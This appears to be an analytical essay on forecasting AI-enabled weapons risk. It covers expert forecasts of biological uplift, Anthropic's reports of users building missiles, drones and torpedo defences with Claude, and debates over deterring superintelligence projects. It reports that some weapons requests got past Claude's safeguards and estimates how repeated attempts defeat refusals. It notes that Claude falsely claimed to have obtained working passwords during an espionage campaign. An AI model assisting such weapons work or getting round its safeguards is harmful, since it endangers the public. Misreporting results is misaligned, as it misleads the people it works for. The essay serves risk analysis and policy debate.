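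The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The participants' opinions also point to a modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI thought the AI was less helpful at the end than near the beginning.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and later models may help more. Its participants were beginners working alone, so the results are relevant to the lower threshold but barely to CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams of trained scientists.

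### Experts overestimated the novices

Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts for the share of people who would complete the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
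| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rate, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is to learn alone. But the virologists mainly overestimated how often novices would succeed. Their two median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, almost exactly what the pooled analysis later estimated for the core tasks. This may be luck, since the groups were small and a ratio of two medians is a crude measure. Still, it suggests that the group that best forecast the success rate was not the one that best forecast uplift, which is what the thresholds are about.

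After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast for people with AI was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. Repeating the trial would be a good test of both the models and the forecasters' accuracy.

### From a test score to the risk of an epidemic

In an earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) linked test scores to forecasts of harm. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that chance would change if AI reached particular levels of capability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert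 put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems.

The experts thought the risk would multiply by five once AI reached that level, which most participants expected to happen after 2030. When the researchers checked with SecureBio, their partner on the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, more than five years earlier than the experts had predicted.

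Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk for 2028 is already 1.5%. But the forecasters who predicted the laboratory trial's results gave a median of 0.3% when surveyed after o3 had reached that level, even though their question also counted outbreaks costing at least $1 trillion. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

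The two panels contained different people, so the difference between their forecasts isn't a change of mind. A test may look more important before a model passes it. The experts may have imagined that an AI with that score would be so good at virology that beginners could use it to do dangerous work, but a model then reached the score without making beginners that capable. The trial supports this explanation. The later panel may also have expected companies' safeguards to hold. In either case, a forecast of the form "if AI reaches X, the risk will be Y" can fail even when X happens, because the forecasters were using X as a proxy for something else.

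As with the tournament's forecasts of nuclear use, the outcome will hardly help to choose between the numbers. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by a factor of only 1.01.

Broader questions produce much higher figures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about the following five years. On average, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with practical safeguards. The biological estimate of 0.3% a year, if steady, adds up to about 1.5% over five years. Differences in scope and method partly explain the gap. The larger estimate includes cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and financial losses above $100 billion, and a few very high answers can raise it because it is an average. The biological estimates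 are medians, and they also include accidents that have nothing to do with AI or weapons.

### More people able, but how many willing?

Crossing a lower threshold such as CB-1 means that more people could do serious harm if they tried. The effect on the risk depends on who those people are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people in the world could carry out a certain attack, and that each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is 0.2%. Then a model raises the number of capable people to 100,000:

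| How inclined the 80,000 newcomers are to attack | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| A tenth as inclined as the original 20,000 | 0.28% |
| Equally inclined | 1% |
| Ten times as inclined | About 8% |

Crossing the same threshold could lead to almost no change or to a fortyfold increase. Trained scientists have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice, so the newcomers may include more dangerous people. But untrained people who want to kill may prefer a simpler weapon. Testing a model cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how people behave.

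Crossing an upper threshold such as CB-2 would add fewer actors, because few teams have millions of dollars and trained scientists, and would mainly increase the damage that each could do. These actors include states, and a better model does not make a state's decision to build such a weapon any easier to observe. Even watching users closely may not reveal their intent. Anthropic banned working scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, but it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Dangerous questions can look much like biologists' legitimate ones, just as the Soviet vaccine plants looked like ordinary ones.

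### The case for acting on capability alone

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a warning doesn't need to identify an attacker. Karnofsky's main argument for setting thresholds in advance is that the important safeguards are hard to build. When he wrote, the problem of making a model reliably refuse dangerous requests was still unsolved, and protecting a model from theft takes long preparation. A company that waited for evidence of a plot would start too late. It also has much more control over what its model will help people do than over what they want to do.

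This is a strong argument, partly because a false alarm does relatively little harm. A company that acts on capability delays a product and annoys some customers, whereas the governments that acted on Iran's capability went to war. Axios reports that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. That is a real drawback, especially for people trying to repair software flaws, but most people would accept it to avoid even a small chance of thousands of deaths.

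The argument justifies safeguards, but it doesn't make the threshold a good predictor of attacks. Nobody can yet measure the lead time, because none of these models is publicly known to have caused harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. A threshold also stays crossed, so once every leading model is above CB-1, that fact no longer helps distinguish a dangerous year from a quiet one, much as membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped distinguishing countries when nearly all had joined.

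The state of the safeguards may be more informative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also kept their leading models closed and protected them against users' attempts to get round the rules, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Those protections are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once, although OpenAI has other defences behind them. A company's safeguards also protect only its own models. If another developer releases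 a model of similar ability for anyone to download, the number of capable people will rise even if the first company meets every requirement of its own policy.

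## Weapons projects found in the usage records of an AI company

Capability thresholds concern what a model could help people do, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can also examine what people ask it to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six weapons projects that the company found among such requests, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the report came out on 10 September and covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

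Intelligence agencies have usually had to infer a weapons project from buildings, purchases or wreckage. Usage records contain some of the work itself, often with the user's explanation of its purpose.

### A rocket test in northern Yemen

The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers, mainly to write guidance software. Anthropic blocked many of their requests, but some got past its safeguards.

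The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic infers the failure from the users' return to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. It has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, and it admits that it saw only part of their programme. It banned the accounts and gave information to "public- and private-sector partners", without naming them or describing what they did with it. By then the group had built simulation software that works without Claude.

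Anthropic did not say who the users were. El Deeb (2026), in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, points out that the Houthis, a rebel movement backed by Iran, control the area. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the movement's political bureau, replied that it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think the Houthis would rely on open sources for their weapons. His reply is weak evidence, because he would probably have given it whether or not the users belonged to the movement. The Houthis already have many missiles and drones, so a missile project in their territory is much less surprising than one in a country without such weapons.

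A missile needs hardware as well as software, and according to an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the Houthis need imported components at every level of weapons assembly. In March 2026 forces of Yemen's recognized government stopped a ship on its way from Iran, the third interception in less than 20 days, though its cargo was copper wire and medicines. A forecaster estimating when the rocket might reach Houthi units would probably learn more from such cargoes than from the group's code.

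### The Chinese, Russian and Iranian cases

The other five projects had not reached a live test, as far as Anthropic could see:

| Users, as Anthropic describes them | What they used Claude for | How far the work went |
|---|---|---|
| China-based, associated with a defence manufacturer | A system to intercept torpedoes | A specification, a proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the software |
| China-based military researcher | Choosing which radars and air defences to attack first | Twelve versions of the software |
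| China-based editor leading a team of three | Studying foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials |
| Russian freelancers | A swarm of armed drones | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Buying goods with both civilian and military uses | Price requests, tender documents and briefings |

The torpedo project had reached the stage of seeking approval, at least on paper. Its user wrote the specification to persuade a Chinese defence manufacturer to proceed to certification and operational testing, and intended the proposal for the Chinese navy. The usage records give an unusually clear view of a weapon between an idea and a funded programme. But the user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector, and Anthropic could not attribute the work to any particular organization.

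Anthropic listed an Iranian case among its surveillance cases. A user with links to Iran compiled public information about American naval forces in the region and had Claude help turn it into targeting recommendations. This work is closer to using a weapon than a torpedo proposal is, although nobody in the case was building one. The report therefore contains six military cases, or seven if the reader includes this one from the surveillance chapter.

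### The argument over GTG-1002

Outsiders had already argued about this kind of evidence in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation, labelled GTG-1002, that the company discovered that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the main steps and had to check Claude's results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

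That percentage excludes the hardest part of the work, which was building the system that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had to build it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without that system.

Klein also described some of the evidence for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets would interest China's Ministry of State Security. In the usage logs, people worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Office hours alone are weak evidence, since several other countries share China's time zone. The holiday is slightly stronger evidence, although someone who wanted to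 look Chinese could observe it too. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not disclose.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that an intruder leaves behind. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that without them, other organizations can't tell whether the same attackers have broken into their own systems. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with companies and research laboratories. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often people had to step in and which tasks AI had really made faster.

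Tiffany Saade, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a closely watched American model, when they had private ones. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. If she is right, a government can plant evidence in usage records to display its capabilities. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the better tool and the hackers hoped to avoid detection. The later cases fit that explanation better, because many of the users tried to hide who they were or what they were doing.

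### What the records reveal about purpose

When Iraq said that its aluminium tubes were for rockets, American analysts could examine the tubes and the explanation, but not what Iraqi engineers were telling their managers. In the Russian procurement case, Anthropic could see both the explanation and the internal account. The manager wanted German measuring instruments and claimed that the customer would use them for civilian biomedical work. In briefings for a superior, which Claude helped to write, the same manager described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The briefings revealed the evasion but did not establish what every customer wanted the goods for.

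Midway through the Chinese air-defence software project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including major air bases and an early-warning radar. The change also suggests a purpose far more specific than a general interest in jamming radar. But armed forces plan for many wars they never fight, so it is better evidence of which war the researcher was studying than of a decision to start one.

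Usage records show a user's purpose, but the user may not represent a government. Anthropic thinks the Russian drone developers were a small freelance team, not a state body. They claimed to have money from the defence ministry and two other official programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of their nine accounts were for ordinary freelance work. They had designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. Ukraine's drone makers also moved toward autonomy without a written national strategy, so freelancers' work can matter even if no official ordered it. But a forecaster can't treat every such project as a state's decision.

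### Warning before a test, and proof after it

The Yemeni group's guidance work was in Anthropic's records before the rocket flew, so Anthropic could in principle have used them to anticipate the test. But the users came back afterwards to ask about the failure, so at least one account was still open. Anthropic does not give a date for the test or for its discovery of the group. It acted sooner in the Russian drone case, where the work began in mid-May 2026 and ended no later than the close of the reporting period in August.

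Physical evidence often arrives much later. In December 2023 a missile hit a Norwegian-flagged tanker in the Red Sea, and in July 2024 the Defense Intelligence Agency published an analysis linking the missile to Iran. But a Norwegian insurers' group also examined debris from the ship, and its findings matched, according to the Associated Press' *Yemen Houthi rebels fired an Iranian missile at Norwegian-flagged ship*. Nobody outside Anthropic has published a comparable check of the records from Yemen.

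*Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the group and adds, "Expect more of this", because AI gives expertise to more people. A reader replied under the post that the kind of guidance system Anthropic described was a group project for second-year undergraduates and needed no AI. If the reader is right, Claude helped the group less than Anthropic's account implies. The usage records would still be just as useful as a warning, because they reveal the project whether or not Claude sped it up.

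Weapons projects are hard to find in usage records because students and hobbyists ask similar questions. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10 million users are developing weapons, and that an automatic filter flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. The filter would flag nine weapons developers and about 10,000 innocent users. Investigators would then have to find the nine, so the number of projects a company reports will depend partly on how many investigators it employs.

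### Why reported cases can rise

Malpedia, a library of malware research run by Germany's Fraunhofer organization, lists one group under Anthropic's report of November 2025 and 37 under its report of September 2026. The first report was about a single campaign, while the second covered several months and seven kinds of harm, so these counts don't show a 37-fold increase in misuse.

Even two reports with the same scope would be hard to compare. If a company publishes everything it finds, the number of cases is

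$$N = U \times m \times d$$

where $U$ is the number of users, $m$ the share of them running a weapons project, and $d$ the share of those projects that the company detects. In this invented example, cases triple for three different reasons:

| | Users | Projects per million users | Share detected | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Second year, more misuse | 1 million | 60 | 10% | 6 |
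| Second year, more users | 3 million | 20 | 10% | 6 |
| Second year, better detection | 1 million | 20 | 30% | 6 |

The increase could also be due to chance, since a company that finds four cases a year on average could easily find two in one year and six in the next. Telling the explanations apart would require knowing what share of projects the company detected, and it can't know that because it can't count the ones it missed.

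The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic described developing conventional weapons as a new kind of abuse. Such work was new to the company's reports, but earlier projects may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since built tests of how well its models can do weapons work and added filters to detect and block such requests, so it may well find more projects next year even if no more people attempt them.

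Weapons projects may also be easier to detect in some countries than in others. Anthropic doesn't offer its service in China or Russia, so an account used there already breaks its rules, which gives investigators a reason to look. A project in a country where Claude is legally on sale wouldn't give them that reason. That no such country is on the list of six is therefore weak evidence that nobody there is doing similar work.

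The company then chooses what to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has identified. A second rocket project might go unmentioned because it is less novel, so the published number could fall while misuse rose. WDBO notes that the report came out while Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. A company in that position might want to look vigilant, but it also has reason to keep embarrassing failures quiet. These motives are a reason not to treat the published cases as a representative sample, though they don't make the cases false.

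Anthropic has released some figures that are closer to a sample. In a separate study, it analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, although these too are only the accounts it caught. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If it repeated that search every year with the same method, the results would show the trend much better than its most striking cases do.

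### What shared reporting would add

Users banned by one AI company can move to another. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts behind a platform that served virologists, some of whom had links to military institutions. The operator regained access within days, and the platform also used a competitor's model. If each company publishes only what it found itself, readers may count one project twice or underestimate its size. Anthropic shares findings with other developers when it discovers that a group has used their models, but the public rarely sees the combined findings.

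Pooled records could give a rough estimate of how many groups remain undetected. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many of a second catch carry the mark. Suppose several weapons groups all use the services of two companies. One company finds 20 groups, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second company has found a quarter of the first company's 20, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be about 60. The companies know of 30 groups between them, so about 30 remain undetected.

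This works only if the companies search independently. If the first company's tips led the second to five more groups that the first had already found, the second would have 20 groups on its list, the overlap would be ten, and the estimate would drop to 40 although nothing else had changed. The companies would need to record which of them found each group first. Groups that are good at hiding from one company are probably good at hiding from the other, which would also make the estimate too low.

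A second company's records could confirm the first one's account, as the insurers' examination of the debris did for the missile in the Red Sea. There is little to compare so far. Anthropic believes that no company had published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its platform before September 2026. Rivals may hesitate to admit that people use their models for such work, and customers may dislike the scrutiny. Another reader of Schneier's post objected that a company that looks for weapons projects has access to everyone's code and instructions. Customers with legal secrets might move to models that nobody monitors.

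### How soon the work could move out of sight

Anyone can download an open model and run it on private computers, where its developer can't see the requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. The Russian drone team began its project in mid-May, and Anthropic disclosed it on 10 September, just under four months later. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, open models were by then nearly as good as the best closed model available when the team started.

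The delay may be longer for some military tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compares how well AI models write software that steers a simulated drone into a vehicle. In the easiest setting, software written by Claude Opus 5 hit a parked car on 80% of launches, compared with 15% for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Across 540 launches in nine settings, Opus 5's software hit the target 20% of the time and Kimi K3's hit it 1.6% of the time.

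However, Claude Sonnet 5 managed only 0.7%, or about four hits to Kimi K3's nine. That is too few to show which is better, but the open model was at least in the same range as one of Anthropic's own. The misuse cases involved models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, so an open model may already be able to do some of that work. On another task, working out where people live from their online posts, Kimi K3's typical error was 26 km, compared with 22 km for Opus 5 and 31 km for Sonnet 5. The tests used simulations and old public data, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

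Some users had already moved part of their work to other models. The Chinese air-defence researcher ran a private model alongside Claude. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models, so the ban did not stop it. The groups still in a company's records are likely to be those that most need the extra quality of a closed model or worry least about detection. A rich state with good models of its own has less reason to use the company's models.

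If half of the weapons groups switched to open models next year, and nothing else changed, the number of cases Anthropic found would fall by about half. A reader could easily mistake the drop for success in preventing misuse.

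## How a state's turn from advanced AI to decisive weapons might be noticed

A state with its own models and data centres leaves no usage records for an outside company to examine. Some strategists fear that such a state could use very advanced AI to gain a weapon or a military lead that its rivals can't counter. Nothing like this has happened, so there are no past cases to use for estimating a base rate or testing an indicator.

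### The feared event

These strategists usually have one of two kinds of AI in mind, and there is no agreed test for either. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them at nearly all.

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) of the research organization RAND asks what the government would do if a company announced a model that could replace a million programmers as good as the top 1%. He fears that such a model could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", like a cyberattack so complete that the victim can't strike back by the same means. He also describes a slower danger, in which AI changes what wins wars, for instance by making it harder for forces to hide. The states that adopted AI best would then gain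 the most, and Mitre notes that adopting a new technology has usually mattered more than discovering it first.

An army's reorganization around AI would be much easier to see coming than a cyber weapon, because the army has to retrain people and buy equipment for years, whereas a cyber weapon can remain software until someone uses it.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example that it does not present as a prediction. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, the field would have made a century's progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Those submarines deter attack because they are hard to find. The paper also reports that experts disagree about whether AI will speed up science at all, since some think it could keep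 researchers attached to flawed theories for longer.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. A strike that destroyed all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The opponent could also use decoys, move its forces at random or disconnect its systems from networks. Fearon worries more about AI giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction.

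His argument against a perfect first strike is strong, but it doesn't rule out smaller advantages, and leaders may not believe it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do. A government could start a war to stop a rival from getting a decisive weapon, even if the rival was never going to get one.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

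The best-known proposal for preventing a bid for such a weapon is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works as follows:

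1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and so gain a "strategic monopoly" on power.
2. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and build ever better successors. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls.
3. Rivals can't rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they watch one another's projects.
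4. If a project looks threatening, they disrupt it, beginning with covert sabotage and going on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres.
5. Each state expects this response, so none makes an all-out bid for dominance.

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) they threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished. MAIM therefore depends on states detecting a project early enough to sabotage it. A rival that expects to stay hidden has little reason to hold back.

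According to Pruet and colleagues, a state that is behind in AI loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI improves gradually. But if a small lead can abruptly become decisive, attacking may look better than waiting for defeat. The temptation to attack is therefore strongest when there would be the least time to gather evidence. The paper also describes an intermediate case, in which AI becomes extraordinary only in one narrow area, such as cybersecurity.

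### Would rivals see the project in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks a state's turn from advanced AI to decisive weapons might go unnoticed. His first reason is that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because a better algorithm can achieve the same result with less of all three. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 was a commercial product its makers wanted people to notice, so a hidden project would presumably be harder to spot.

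Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. The work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and some have several sites. Spying can also provoke a rival, especially since an agent who can measure progress can often steal the technology too. Arnold expects states to respond with secrecy and false information about how far behind they are.

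He fears that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and prepare to sabotage what is really a national cloud-computing service, or that they might miss a new model design.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also think the projects are fairly visible. Leading AI development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because of their size and heat. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to get in. They write that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act.

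The first part of this reply is fair as a defence of MAIM against the alternatives, but anyone who makes it concedes Arnold's point about forecasting. The rest depends heavily on speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals have a 15% chance each month of recognizing a project for what it is, and then need two months to prepare a response. If the final stage takes 18 months, they have a 93% chance of acting in time. If it takes three months, the chance is 15%, and if it takes six weeks, they have no chance. Rivals could improve these odds by preparing their sabotage in advance, but that would also make it easier to act on a mistake.

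False alarms could be common even if analysts were usually right. If a state watches 20 large foreign projects a year, none of them a bid for dominance, and has a 2% chance of misjudging each one, it has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and an 87% chance over five years. Sabotage in response to an alarm would prevent anyone from learning whether the alarm was justified, as with the strikes on Iran.

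Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, describes the proposal's red lines as "unclear and unmonitorable". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors, is a clear enough line, and that vague lines can deter too. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid would be obvious to everyone, while a data centre running an intelligence recursion may look, from outside, exactly like one answering customers' questions.

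Hendrycks and Khoja think a state gives its rivals ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions if it protects its data centres against attack, refuses to negotiate and carries on despite limited sabotage. This seems too confident, because a state has an obvious defensive reason to protect its data centres after sabotage. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the bombing was ambiguous for much the same reason.

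### Six possible signs

Analysts could watch for several kinds of change. The lead times below are rough guesses at how long after each sign a state would have a usable decisive capability, since nobody has observed this happen.

| Sign | Why it might be alarming | Innocent explanation | Likely lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction and power use | The most advanced AI needs very large facilities | Demand from ordinary customers | One to three years |
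| Chip purchases | A state may be gathering hardware for a secret project | A national cloud service, or fear of export controls | Six months to two years |
| Researchers moving into secret work | A weapons project needs the best people | A start-up that hasn't announced its product, or routine work for a classified customer | One to three years |
| Fewer publications | The results have become militarily useful | Commercial secrecy | Unknown; up to five years in the 1940s |
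| Military procurement | The armed forces are preparing to use a new capability | Ordinary modernization | Months to years for hardware; perhaps none for software |
| Nationalization | The government wants sole control of the best models | Protection against theft, a safety scare, or the rescue of a failing company | A few months to two years |

The first two signs are closely linked, since a new data centre needs chips. Both are also very common among companies with no military purpose. Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that private US investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and report that the largest cloud companies were spending several times as much on infrastructure the next year. They think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. A government could therefore gain a powerful tool for weapons research without any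 unusual item appearing in its defence budget.

The state could also use existing data centres. Suppose a secret project needs 100,000 chips for three months. If the state has to build a data centre first, satellite images may show the construction two years before the project starts. If it takes over part of a commercial one, there is no construction to see and power use may barely change, so the warning before the project ends falls from more than two years to three months at most. Customers losing access without explanation might be a better clue than construction, though companies also limit access when demand exceeds supply.

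Nationalization of an AI company would probably be a clearer sign of a turn to weapons in the United States than in China. Arnold notes that leading Chinese companies have close ties to the government and must assist it whenever it asks, so the government may never need to take one over. An American government that wanted exclusive control of a model would have to change a company's ownership or legal obligations, which would be hard to do quietly. Even so, a takeover could be a response to the lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja describe rather than a step toward weapons.

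Procurement reveals more about some weapons than others. AI might design a much better submarine detector inside a data centre, but a navy would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. A new missile defence would need interceptors, radars and tests. These preparations would come late, but they would be much more specific evidence than a chip order. A cyberattack might need no such preparations. The American contracts with AI companies are too general to indicate work on a particular weapon.

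### What Flyorov noticed in the physics journals

In one famous case, a scientist inferred a secret weapons project from missing publications. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and almost nothing about nuclear fission. The leading researchers had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

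Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun withholding their papers on fission in 1940, at first voluntarily, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The silence therefore gave about five years' warning, and a little over three years remained when Flyorov wrote his letter. The letter may not have changed much, because Soviet spies had already reported on British research into a bomb.

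The inference was good because the silence was unusual. Fission had been one of the liveliest subjects in physics, physicists built their careers on publishing, and few companies stood to gain from keeping the results secret. Many physicists had left to work on radar during the war, but their departure would not so easily explain why a whole subject disappeared while journals continued to print other physics.

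Suppose that a field like fission would fall silent 90% of the time if a government had started a secret weapons project, and 2% of the time otherwise. An analyst who put the chance of a project at 5% should raise it to about 70% on noticing the silence. An AI company, however, might stop publishing its methods 95% of the time if it were part of a secret project and 80% of the time if it only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors. The same analyst would then go from 5% to about 6%. (These numbers are invented.)

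Silence is stronger evidence when it comes from organizations that used to be open. Arnold notes that leading Chinese firms increasingly release models that anyone can download. If several of them stopped at the same time, and their best-known researchers also stopped appearing at conferences, an observer would have some reason to suspect a secret weapons program, as Flyorov did. Even then, the companies might have decided to charge for their models, or the government might have restricted exports of them.

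Inferring from continued publication that nothing is hidden would be a worse mistake than inferring secret work from a drop in publication. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Fearon, expect commercial AI breakthroughs to remain fairly public because companies want to attract customers and investors, but they add that a state could use this visible work to hide military work. Secret discoveries also don't always reduce publication. Pruet and colleagues recall that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography (which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key) years before anyone described it openly. There was no drop in publication to notice because no research on the subject had been published.

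### Is computing power still worth tracking?

Governments have paid more attention to computing power than to any other sign, partly because they can count chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations as a possible security risk. Gupta and Reddie use the term "LLM Mirage" for the belief behind such rules, that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

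Their counterexamples are specialized systems. Ukrainian forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on computers with roughly one-fourteenth the power of a high-end Nvidia H200 chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is designed for training software to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. If training such software took $10^{18}$ calculations, an invented but modest figure, someone could train a hundred million versions before the combined total reached the threshold in Biden's order.

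Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained two leading models, DeepSeek-R1 and Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with American export controls. The controls keep changing. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued broad limits on chip exports, and within four months it announced that it would withdraw them. In December the Trump administration allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved customers in China. A rise in Chinese purchases since then might reflect the new American rule more than any new Chinese plan.

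This is a convincing case against using computing power to predict the spread of AI-guided drones or targeting software. It is a weaker case against monitoring computing power for signs of superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect to require enormous data centres. They want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track bomb material. Pruet and colleagues also report that the first developers to reach important levels of ability had enormous computing resources, although algorithms have improved very fast too.

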